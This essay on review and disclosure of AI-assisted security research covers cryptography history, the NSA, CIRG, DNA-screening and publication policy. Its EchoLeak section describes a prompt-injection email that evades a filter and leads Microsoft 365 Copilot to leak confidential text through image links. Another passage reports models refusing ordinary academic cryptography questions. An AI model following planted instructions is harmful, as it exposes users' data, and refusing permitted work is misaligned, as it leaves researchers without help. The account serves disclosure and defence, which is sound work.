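The critics' distrust of secrecy goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Cryptographers now usually say that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, because a user who loses a key can make another in seconds, but nobody can quickly change a design that millions of devices share. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

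Castro's history of government encryption policy describes a case where keeping a design secret failed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt communications while government agencies held spare keys. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher and kept it classified. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device built on the same system and found that users could defeat the spare-key mechanism. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try false values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The administration eventually abandoned the scheme, though much of the reason was opposition from companies and researchers.

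Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on obscurity for security. A designer who counts on secrecy may leave weaknesses in place, and people who might have found and reported them never get to look. They extend the argument from designs to flaws by observing that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has written up. Suppressing the write-up therefore leaves the flaw for the next person to find.

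That extension is weaker than the original principle. Kerckhoffs was advising people who design systems, and his advice does not settle what to do with a working attack on a system that millions of people already use. Publishing the attack can save a criminal months or years of research, even though the flaw already existed. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally favour some form of coordinated disclosure and widely believe that findings should eventually be published. Security practice therefore gives critics a good argument against keeping a finding secret indefinitely, but only a weak one against a delay with an end date.

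Partial secrecy does another kind of harm, which Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, saw in the days after the December 2 warnings. The agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses but did not say in what, so the people who run computer systems had to rely on hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised them to assume that both main families of public-key encryption were at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, relayed a source's claim that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use that word more loosely than other people do. Operators who don't know which of these is right can't decide what to replace first. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade will take important systems down, and told Democracy Now!,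 in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), that the government should give much clearer information.

*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that by December 7 The New York Times had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Because the secret had not held, the case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker. Defenders of secrecy can argue that naming it would tell attackers where to look, and that a weakness is often much easier to find once people know it exists.

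### Researchers the rules would not reach

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (Wheatley 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Goldwasser likewise doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within national borders or a few laboratories. A US rule would bind American companies and people working in the United States, while a group in Beijing or Paris could continue. If that group found an attack, Americans would have given up the chance to find it and repair the damage first. Foreigners have also done much of the work that protects Americans. Two Belgians, for example, designed AES, which won a public competition run by NIST.

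Taken alone, this argument would also count against coordinated disclosure, which does not bind foreign researchers either. Yet Castro and Goldwasser support coordinated disclosure because even a short head start lets somebody install a fix. A rule can also keep an attack from criminals when it can't keep it from a foreign intelligence service. And secrets in mathematics have sometimes lasted, as when outsiders took some 16 years to publish the technique that IBM and the NSA had kept secret in the 1970s. Whether that could happen again depends on how soon others catch up.

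The argument is stronger against stopping research than against delaying publication. A company that finds an attack knows what it has to repair while it waits six months to publish. If it stops looking for attacks, it learns nothing, and any rival that keeps looking has time to catch up. Wheatley reports that Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated at having to stop.

### Academics and small companies

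Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, calls the safety worries legitimate but thinks broad restrictions could be catastrophic for public research. The NSA has tried at various times over the past half-century to limit independent work on encryption. Grubbs fears it could now succeed without a new law, because researchers increasingly depend on AI models that a few companies control.

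Some of this was already happening when Grubbs wrote on December 8. Colleagues had told Grubbs that leading models had begun refusing ordinary academic questions about cryptography, including some that the same models would have answered weeks earlier. Also on December 8, Anthropic announced new limits on using its Claude models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The limits apply to every customer, including security professionals in its vetting programme. Anthropic conceded that they might block legitimate work, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory. The same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, might be available only to governments and national laboratories.

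Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, so the limits could block most of their work and still affect that few sessions.

Grubbs expects the engineers who have to replace weak encryption to feel the effects first. They need to understand an attack, find the systems it affects and design substitutes, and AI models can help with each step. Large companies would probably negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers would not. In the medium term, some American academics might move to Europe and others into AI laboratories, where their work would be secret. Some of the best foreign students would study elsewhere. Grubbs admits that the immediate effect on universities would look trivial, since professors can go back to pen and paper. The rest is prediction without supporting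 figures, though it is plausible that a researcher would avoid a country where they needed a clearance to work.

A supporter of review can fairly reply that almost none of this follows from review. If the NSA only had to see significant findings before publication, an academic without a clearance could still use the models, do the work and submit the paper. The clearance requirements and the limits on models are what exclude academics. Even those could be narrower. A company could open its models to vetted university groups without requiring citizenship or secrecy. Grubbs criticizes broad restrictions and poorly designed safeguards, so the argument leaves room for narrower limits like these. But the supporter should then say plainly that review does not require the other restrictions. Reuters had reported only that the NSA was considering limits on commercial users, while Democracy Now! described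 a directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research.

### A reviewer that also breaks codes

A reviewer ought to want the public to be safe. The NSA wants that, but it also wants to read foreign communications, and a weakness that endangers the public may let it do so. According to Wheatley, Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. The agency's spending suggests how much it has at stake. *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work* puts the NSA's 2013 budget at $10.3 billion, of which about $1 billion went to "cryptanalysis and exploitation services".

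Critics most often cite the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which software makes encryption keys. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. NIST included the method in a 2006 standard that the NSA had helped write.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it starts from a secret number s, uses sQ to produce its output and uses sP to make the next secret. Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = eQ, for a number e that only they knew. That person could take the output, reconstruct sQ and multiply it by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, they could then work out the next secret and predict everything the generator produces from then on. The output leaves out 16 bits of the point, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities quickly.

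Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out in 2007 that such a back door was possible. They could not show that anyone held e, and the standard stayed in place. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden took from the NSA, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then told people to stop using it and withdrew it the following year. Castro concludes that the affair damaged confidence in government involvement in cryptographic standards.

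The NSA's influence on a standard differs from a power to review papers, but the case shows what such a power could be used for. If a first-look rule had covered Shumow and Ferguson's finding, they would have had to show it first to the agency with the most to lose from it. The case also shows that openness may not be enough, since the two researchers published their warning and it still took a leak six years later to get rid of the method.

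The NSA's record is mixed, which gives defenders of review a reply. Besides helping with the Data Encryption Standard, the agency told Microsoft in January 2020 about a serious flaw in how Windows checked cryptographic certificates, though its own hackers could have exploited the flaw. It said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure comes from the agency itself and counts every flaw equally, so the rest could include the most valuable ones.

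Soghoian thinks that when the government wants to keep a weakness secret, people outside the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment should take part in the decision. Officials from several agencies already make such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs the value of exploiting a flaw against the value of having it fixed. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, also calls for reform. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the government must change how it keeps some flaws for its own operations because AI will find so many of them.

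An independent panel would answer much of the objection about motives, but it would need experts. NIST was supposed to be the independent body in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, but it relied on the NSA's mathematicians. A panel could do better by including academic cryptographers and publishing its reasons after a fixed period. But those academics would need access to the secret findings, and Soghoian reports that experts who already have such access risk losing it if they speak publicly.

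### Whether the argument carries over to AI models

All four critics write about encryption. Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers could learn from the same tradition. They find that outside researchers can discover faults in an AI model that its developer has missed, as they do in software. Yet many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the necessary tests, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. Computer security went through a similar period of lawsuits and threats before companies began paying people to report flaws. Hall and colleagues also think public scrutiny matters more when people cannot avoid a technology, as when police forces or welfare offices use AI to make decisions about them. They therefore see wider deployment as a reason for more openness, which is nearly the reverse of the doubt Brundage and colleagues raised.

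Arguments for disclosure in computer security are mainly about whether companies should reveal how their systems work, and a company can do that without anyone publishing instructions for an attack. A bigger problem is that flaws in AI models can be hard to fix. When someone breaks an encryption scheme, engineers can switch to another, however slowly. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and more than a decade of work has produced partial defences but no general fix. An attack designed for one model often works on others, so warning one developer may not be enough. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. For reasons like these, Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 against applying the disclosure habits of computer security to AI.

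Hall and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI presents problems that other security-critical systems do not. But the difficulty of repairing a model also weakens the case for a short delay before publication. If no fix is coming, waiting 90 days for one achieves nothing, and customers who might have stopped using the model go on trusting it. A delay could still give a hospital time to put a person back in charge of a decision, or a developer time to withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. But if nobody can repair the flaw or withdraw the model, a reviewer would have to choose between allowing publication and keeping the flaw secret for as long as people use the model.

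## The case for limited review run by researchers and laboratories

Supporters of limited review point out that reviewers can delay worrying research or restrict who sees it, as well as publish or suppress it. They would review only the few kinds of research where misuse could do serious harm, have experts in the field run the review, and expect delay or restricted sharing more often than refusal. Other research would be published as openly as it is now. Goldwasser and Castro come close to this position, since both accept coordinated disclosure of dangerous findings but don't want the government to stop the research.

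AI researchers developed most of the case for limited review between 2019 and 2023, with research on AI in mind. The two clearest examples of such review in practice came later and involved research done with AI, one on DNA screening and the other on encryption. Review was easier in these cases because a researcher can warn the maker of a faulty screening program but can't warn everyone whom a new AI capability might hurt.

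### Proposals for research on AI

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A few weeks later it hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group of technology companies, academics and civil society organisations, to explore whether review before publication could work. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described the dinner in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough that someone might misuse, including its paper, code, training data and trained model. The breakthroughs were in generating video, finding vulnerabilities in software, and holding conversations or understanding written text.

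Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that such a panel may do better to think about delay than prohibition. If one laboratory withholds a result, another may well publish a similar one within months or a few years, so the panel has to ask who could use that time, and for what. Many guests thought it better to consider misuse when designing a project, because changing a plan is easier than finishing the work and then withholding it. Several doubted that a laboratory could keep a large advance secret at all, and said that leaks sometimes push an organisation into deciding before it is ready.

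The hosts also polled 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some thought openness was still best in almost every case, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

In 2021, the Partnership on AI published a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with six recommendations, two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who spot bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in ordinary peer review and set up a separate process for judging papers by risk.

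Under this plan, several people look at the same work at different stages, and most do so as a matter of routine, without a special trigger. None of the six recommendations by itself forbids publication. The Partnership was trying to make thinking about consequences a habit in a field that had never had one, and its concerns went well beyond the risk of helping attackers.

The Partnership on AI also outlined something closer to a review board. A researcher facing a difficult publication decision could consult a pool of outside experts, including security specialists, social scientists, people from affected communities and science-fiction writers, who are good at imagining how things go wrong. The experts would sign nondisclosure agreements so that companies could trust them with unpublished work. Their advice would not be binding, but a researcher who followed it might earn a stamp of approval.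 For reviews inside a company, the Partnership suggested identifying low-risk papers quickly, because researchers will avoid a process they find too cumbersome.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which ran two workshops with the Partnership on AI in May 2020, suggested making publication requirements stricter the higher peer reviewers rate a paper's risk. That would spare most authors extra requirements, but it relies on ordinary reviewers to notice danger, and the Partnership pointed out that AI researchers rarely have training in risk assessment.

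The strictest of these proposals is *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023). It recommended that the leading AI laboratories set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their own safety and security teams. A questionnaire about catastrophic risk would come before any decision to publish a finding or share a model. The laboratory could also keep findings in a private repository that records when each one arrived. This record would ease one of the Partnership's worries, that a cautious researcher loses credit for a discovery to someone who publishes first.

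Wasil and colleagues leaned towards caution because a laboratory can release a finding later but can't take one back. Besides guarding against attackers, they wanted to stop careless developers from building systems that nobody could control, and to reduce the competitive pressure between laboratories. A board with those aims might withhold an efficient training method that no criminal could use, because it would help a reckless competitor catch up. That goes beyond security review, and it has no natural end. A software maker can patch a flaw within 90 days, but the board would have no similar fix to wait for.

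### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2019

A larger survey found more support for review than the dinner poll had. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Between September 16 and October 13, 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent supported "pre-publication review" for "work that has some chance of adverse impact".

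That wording is easy to agree with. "Some chance" is a low threshold, and "adverse impact" covers a biased hiring program as well as a tool for hackers. Respondents were also endorsing review by machine-learning institutions, so they could agree and still object to review by a government agency.

Many probably would have objected. Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, about half the score that the American public gave it. The survey didn't cover the NSA, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and these researchers probably wouldn't have trusted it much more than the military.

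Like supporters of graded release, the respondents also distinguished between parts of the research. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most respondents also supported openness in general, so the 59% were not a group opposed to it.

The survey closed three years before ChatGPT appeared, when no model could find weaknesses in widely used encryption. Since then, researchers may have become more willing to accept review because the dangers are more concrete, or less willing because they can now see what a government might do with it. Because 83% of those invited didn't reply, the survey was also an imprecise measure of opinion in 2019.

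### Twenty-one cryptographers

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, is the nearest thing to a working expert panel for research done with AI. Its 21 members advise on disclosing a break in encryption, informing the people it affects, and planning systems that can survive one. Fourteen work at American universities, and the rest are in Europe, Singapore or industry. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. No member lists an AI laboratory or a government agency as an affiliation, and all serve in a personal capacity.

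On November 16, 2026, two weeks before CIRG's first public statement, Anthropic sent its unpublished lattice cryptography results to several of the future signatories. Word spread quickly, and by November 26 *Nature* was writing about a possible breakthrough. That weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website, which had a list of eminent names and a placeholder for a statement. People who were already nervous took this as a sign of disaster. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant the post as an announcement (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

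Anthropic published the results on November 30, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment found that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current US post-quantum standards than known attacks that were already impractical. The group's members had used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could, then estimated the computation it would need under assumptions that favoured the attacker. They expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, and said the important question was whether those improvements would reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

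CIRG's advice was mostly for people who run or design such systems. It said organisations should continue moving to post-quantum methods, because delay would leave them with older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily. They should choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes that are based on different mathematics, and design systems so that one scheme can be replaced quickly. CIRG also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Only the laboratories have that information, and other cryptographers need it to judge how much a failed attack proves.

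CIRG's members did this quickly and well. Readers had an independent verdict on the day the mathematics was published, whereas the government's warning two days later left system operators guessing for most of a week. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praised the group but noted the irony that a body formed to give measured advice had fed the speculation by announcing itself. A familiar panel would probably have caused less alarm, which is a good reason to set up such panels before anyone needs them.

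It was also an easy case, because the attack was so far from practical that it hardly mattered whether Anthropic published it in November or the following spring. CIRG did not say it had approved the release, and Anthropic had chosen which cryptographers to consult. Confidentiality was poor. Three researchers who had seen the unpublished paper described it to a reporter on condition of anonymity, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). They wanted to calm people down and did no harm, but if the attack had been practical, criminals could have learned where to look from the same conversation.

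Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) presents CIRG as a possible model for independent oversight of AI discoveries in other sciences too. But CIRG had no visible part in the hard case that arose almost immediately. In their statement on the weaknesses in encryption already in use, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned consulting the government but not CIRG. Some CIRG members may have advised the companies privately, but the public got no independent assessment like the one on November 30.

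Soghoian wants to close that gap by having the government brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government instead of the NSA. The state would still decide what to keep secret, but outsiders could test the official account. Officials would have to accept that experts might contradict them in public.

### A hole in DNA screening

In the second example, researchers did have something dangerous to withhold. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests by comparing them with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft began to investigate whether AI could be used to evade this screening. Protein-design programs can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and perhaps its function, the same. Screening software that looks for familiar sequences might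 therefore miss a toxin redesigned in this way.

The team used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the researchers told the US government and worked with the screening developers on patches. After the patches, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work as the originals did. The team predicted that likelihood by computer and did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory.

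*Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the work began. It describes the weakness, the general method and the results, but leaves out the data and code that would most help someone trying to evade screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds that material and controls access. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. The material is divided into several tiers, from fairly harmless summaries to the most sensitive software, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise not to pass it on. The plan also provides for releasing the material if the danger fades, and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

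According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information. Tiered access addresses a common complaint about redaction, that other scientists can't check a paper with its most important parts missing, because a qualified sceptic can ask for the data and repeat the analysis. The scheme still depends on IBBIS telling a real researcher from a plausible impostor, and on nobody leaking a file that is easy to copy.

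The case also shows why limited review suits some problems better than others. Only a small number of companies make DNA screening software, so the team could find them, tell them in confidence and wait while they repaired their products. In 2019 and 2020 the Partnership on AI considered problems such as realistic fake video, for which it could not say whom to notify. Fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so no software maker is responsible for repairing it. Researchers could notify people who build detection software, but anyone can claim to build it, and even searching for the right people may reveal that the technique exists.

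So the graded outcomes that supporters favour are not equally available for every kind of research. If a result is an attack on a product with an identifiable maker, review can lead to a repair. If it is a new general capability, staged release may slow misuse. The Partnership claimed only that such strategies make misuse harder and less convenient, and perhaps allow time to prepare.

### Authority and accountability

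Critics on both sides can object that nobody elected these reviewers. Supporters of government review will add that the reviewers cannot enforce their decisions. CIRG can't make a laboratory submit a finding or delay publication. Otto noted that when the group appeared, its website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish its conclusions, or whether it had any formal authority. IBBIS controls the files it holds, but it could not have stopped another team from running similar tools and posting everything.

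Boards inside a laboratory can have more authority than outside panels, but they are less independent. A company can give its own safety staff a veto, as Wasil and colleagues would like, and employees will have to obey it. But the company also pays the board members, sets their rules and can overrule them. An outside panel is freer to criticise, as long as it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill to see future findings. CIRG currently appears to depend on that goodwill.

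Review panels without legal power have some advantages. A voluntary delay avoids the constitutional problems that a government order would raise. Panels can also include people from many countries, which is difficult when members need security clearances, and can start work within days. They can exert some peer pressure too, since a laboratory that ignored a warning from most of the world's leading lattice cryptographers would be expected to justify its decision. But this pressure works best on organisations that care about their standing with scientists, and would have little effect on a start-up seeking attention or a state-backed group that never meant to publish.

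The Partnership on AI foresaw that voluntary rules could fail if only some people followed them. A cautious organisation might delay a system while it works on safeguards, and a rival might use the delay to launch its own version without any. A talented young researcher might prefer an employer with no review, because research careers depend on publications. Small organisations might not be able to afford a thorough process. This is presumably why the researchers at the 2019 dinner wanted common standards, though they agreed on little else. But someone has to maintain a common standard, and after seven years AI research has no body with real authority to do so.

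Accountability is easier to improve. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested keeping a record of papers rejected because of risk, including each paper's subfield and institution, so that outsiders could see whether reviewers were treating some groups unfairly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* goes further, with a signed public log and an appeals panel. CIRG could adopt much of this without becoming a government body. For instance, it could publish its rules for choosing cases and declare its members' interests.

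Those interests are real. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, one of the 21, helped design both of the standards whose safety CIRG assessed in November. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT also lists an affiliation with Duality Technologies, the encryption company that Goldwasser co-founded. A competent panel on lattice cryptography would be hard to assemble without people like them, because the people who understand an attack best are often those who built its target. Their interests did little damage in November because Anthropic published the mathematics, and any cryptographer who thought CIRG too lenient on the standards could say so. Conflicts of interest matter much more when the finding stays secret, because outsiders can't check the reviewers' work.

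### Safety as cover for commercial secrecy

Laboratories have always had commercial reasons to keep results to themselves, and a safety review offers a respectable justification for doing so. Brundage and colleagues warned about this in 2018. The Partnership on AI also warned that a company could adopt an overly restrictive publication policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly.

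In 2023 that danger could still look secondary. Wasil and colleagues thought commercial interests often pushed laboratories towards publishing, because papers attract investors and talented staff. But they also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggesting that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end, and Anthropic explaining that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. Both may well have been sincere, but these policies would also have helped their companies keep a lead.

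In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, especially on generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on papers the company considered strategic, and a process in which researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some said the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. According to one account, it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of appearing hostile.

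Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it regularly published such papers after giving affected companies a chance to fix the flaws.

The report shows that a laboratory can hold papers back for months for reasons other than security, using much the same process that a security review would need. It doesn't show a company using security as a pretext, since the staff described most of these restrictions as openly competitive. But outsiders can't tell whether a paper was delayed to protect the public or to protect a product. The claim about unflattering results is the most worrying, because customers and governments need to know when a model performs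 badly or unsafely, and a reviewer who answers to the company's management would find it hard to insist on telling them.

A laboratory's behaviour during the delay is some evidence of its motives. If it is keeping a flaw secret to protect people, it should tell whoever can fix the flaw, including a competitor, and be able to name a date or event that will end the secrecy. By these tests, a paper about flaws in ChatGPT should go to OpenAI at once and to the public later, because withholding it from both protects only the companies involved.

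Outside custody is a stronger safeguard. Once Microsoft's researchers had given their sensitive files to IBBIS, a charity in Geneva, a committee with no stake in Microsoft's products could decide who saw them. A company that only wanted to protect a trade secret would be unlikely to give up that decision. But the files in the protein study had little commercial value, whereas a new way of training a leading model might be worth billions, and no laboratory is likely to deposit that with an outside charity. For such work, outside experts might at most read the paper under a nondisclosure agreement and state publicly whether security justified the delay.

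## Does use in critical systems change the answer?

If nobody relies on a system, an attack on it has no victims, and its designers can still repair it or give it up. Publishing a paper about a flaw at that stage may even prevent harm, because people who know about the flaw are less likely to build anything important on the system. Once hospitals or banks have installed the system, criminals may read the same paper before everyone who needs a repair has received it.

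But wide use also makes knowledge of a system's flaws more valuable to defenders. A bank can't replace a weak component, or watch for attacks on it, until it learns of the weakness. If attackers already know about the flaw, keeping it secret leaves more people exposed when the system is widely used. This is partly why Hall and colleagues treated wider deployment as a reason for openness.

Suppose that N people depend on a system and that a successful attack would do harm h to each of them. Let p be the chance that attackers strike before the flaw is fixed if the researchers keep quiet, and q the chance if they publish. Publishing then changes the expected harm by N × h × (q − p). If publishing helps attackers more than it speeds up the repair, q is larger than p and silence is safer. If attackers already know about the flaw and defenders don't, p is larger and publishing is safer. A larger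 N or h increases the harm from a wrong choice, but it doesn't change which choice is safer.

Wide use is a good reason to pay for a review, since a review costs about the same whether ten people or a billion depend on the system. Wide use isn't enough by itself to justify secrecy, but it affects that choice indirectly, because a million machines usually take longer to repair than a hundred, and attackers can use a published method until the repairs are finished.

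The case for publishing early also assumes that designers will heed the warning. Researchers began publishing ways to fool image classifiers in 2013, when few important systems used classifiers. Carmakers and hospitals adopted them anyway, because they were useful and nobody had a version without the flaw. The early papers, which describe how to exploit that flaw, are still online. The fact that nobody relies on an AI model yet is therefore a weaker reason to publish an attack on it than it would be for a component that engineers can easily replace with a better one.

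### How far critical systems depend on AI

When Brundage and colleagues raised their doubt in 2018, AI was rare in critical systems. It is much more common now, although counts of organisations that "use AI" often include marketing and office software.

In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, up from 58% in 2022. But the firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly important, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Criminals would most want to evade the models that detect fraud and money laundering, and they could profit from a published method immediately. An attack on a program that drafts letters to customers would matter much less.

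The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation doesn't mean doctors use a device often. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two kinds of AI device, for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease, with more than 10,000 claims each. Use has probably grown since, and some hospitals use AI without billing for it separately.

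Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, showed how a tiny change to a photograph of a harmless mole could make a medical classifier label it malignant. But the attacker has to change the image before the software processes it, which a stranger can seldom do. Finlayson and colleagues worried more about people inside the system, such as a clinic that wants an insurer to pay for an unnecessary procedure.

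There is much less data on AI in industrial control. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but that figure does not separate industrial control from other uses, such as writing advertisements. In December 2025 the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia and several partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. They advised that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. Operators more often use AI to predict when a part will fail or to flag odd readings. A published attack could help someone hide a fault from such a model, but the attacker would usually have to break into the plant's network first, and could then do damage in simpler ways.

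The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to pick out objects in satellite and drone images, among other sources. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that it had more than 20,000 active users. An enemy can paint or cover a vehicle without access to any American computer, so a published method for hiding tanks from common image detectors could be useful in a war. A capable army will also be looking for such methods on its own, so the paper matters less to it than to a poorer one.

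Driverless cars are similarly exposed, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that the company's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by January 2025. A federal recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its cars. The danger from published attacks is less clear than laboratory results suggest. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested academic attacks on sign-recognition systems in ordinary commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function, but overall they succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that many cars remember a sign once they have seen it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera for the whole approach. Robotaxis can also check what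 their cameras detect against detailed maps and other sensors.

Attacks on AI models now meet the deployment condition in some settings, most likely fraud detection, military imagery and driving, where an outsider can choose the model's inputs. People in hospitals and factories may depend just as heavily on a model, but a published attack adds less danger if only an insider can use it. A reviewer would have to consider both how an attacker could reach the model and how many people rely on it.

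### An attack on Microsoft's assistant

EchoLeak is a well-documented method of attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter lets them through. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, the software may retrieve the email along with genuine documents, and the model follows the planted instructions. It puts confidential text into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends that text out when it tries to load the image.

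Aim kept the method private for about five months while Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update. Aim then published the details on June 11, 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said it knew of no affected customers.

This was coordinated disclosure of research on AI, and it went smoothly because one company ran the product and could fix it for everyone. The fix blocked this method of attack, but language models still can't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this problem may never be fully solved. Aim's silence protected Copilot's customers, but developers of similar assistants didn't learn until June about a technique that might work on their own products.

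### HAWK and a shortened AES

Research done with AI can produce findings about technology that is widely deployed or not deployed at all. When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July 2026, no working system depended on the scheme. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message or made a piece of software, and it was competing to become a US standard that would resist quantum computers. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) lists 555-byte signatures and fast signing and checking among HAWK's attractions.

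HAWK was one of nine digital signature schemes that NIST advanced to a third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). NIST expected the new round to take about two years. It also wanted people to attack the candidates, as Liu (2025) had told cryptographers in December 2025 in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*.

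HAWK disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who can recognise the original grid under the disguise can recover the secret key. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had publicly shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could reduce the problem to one at most half the size, but they didn't supply a symmetry that broke the updated scheme. Claude Mythos found one in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who worked with the model was not a lattice expert.

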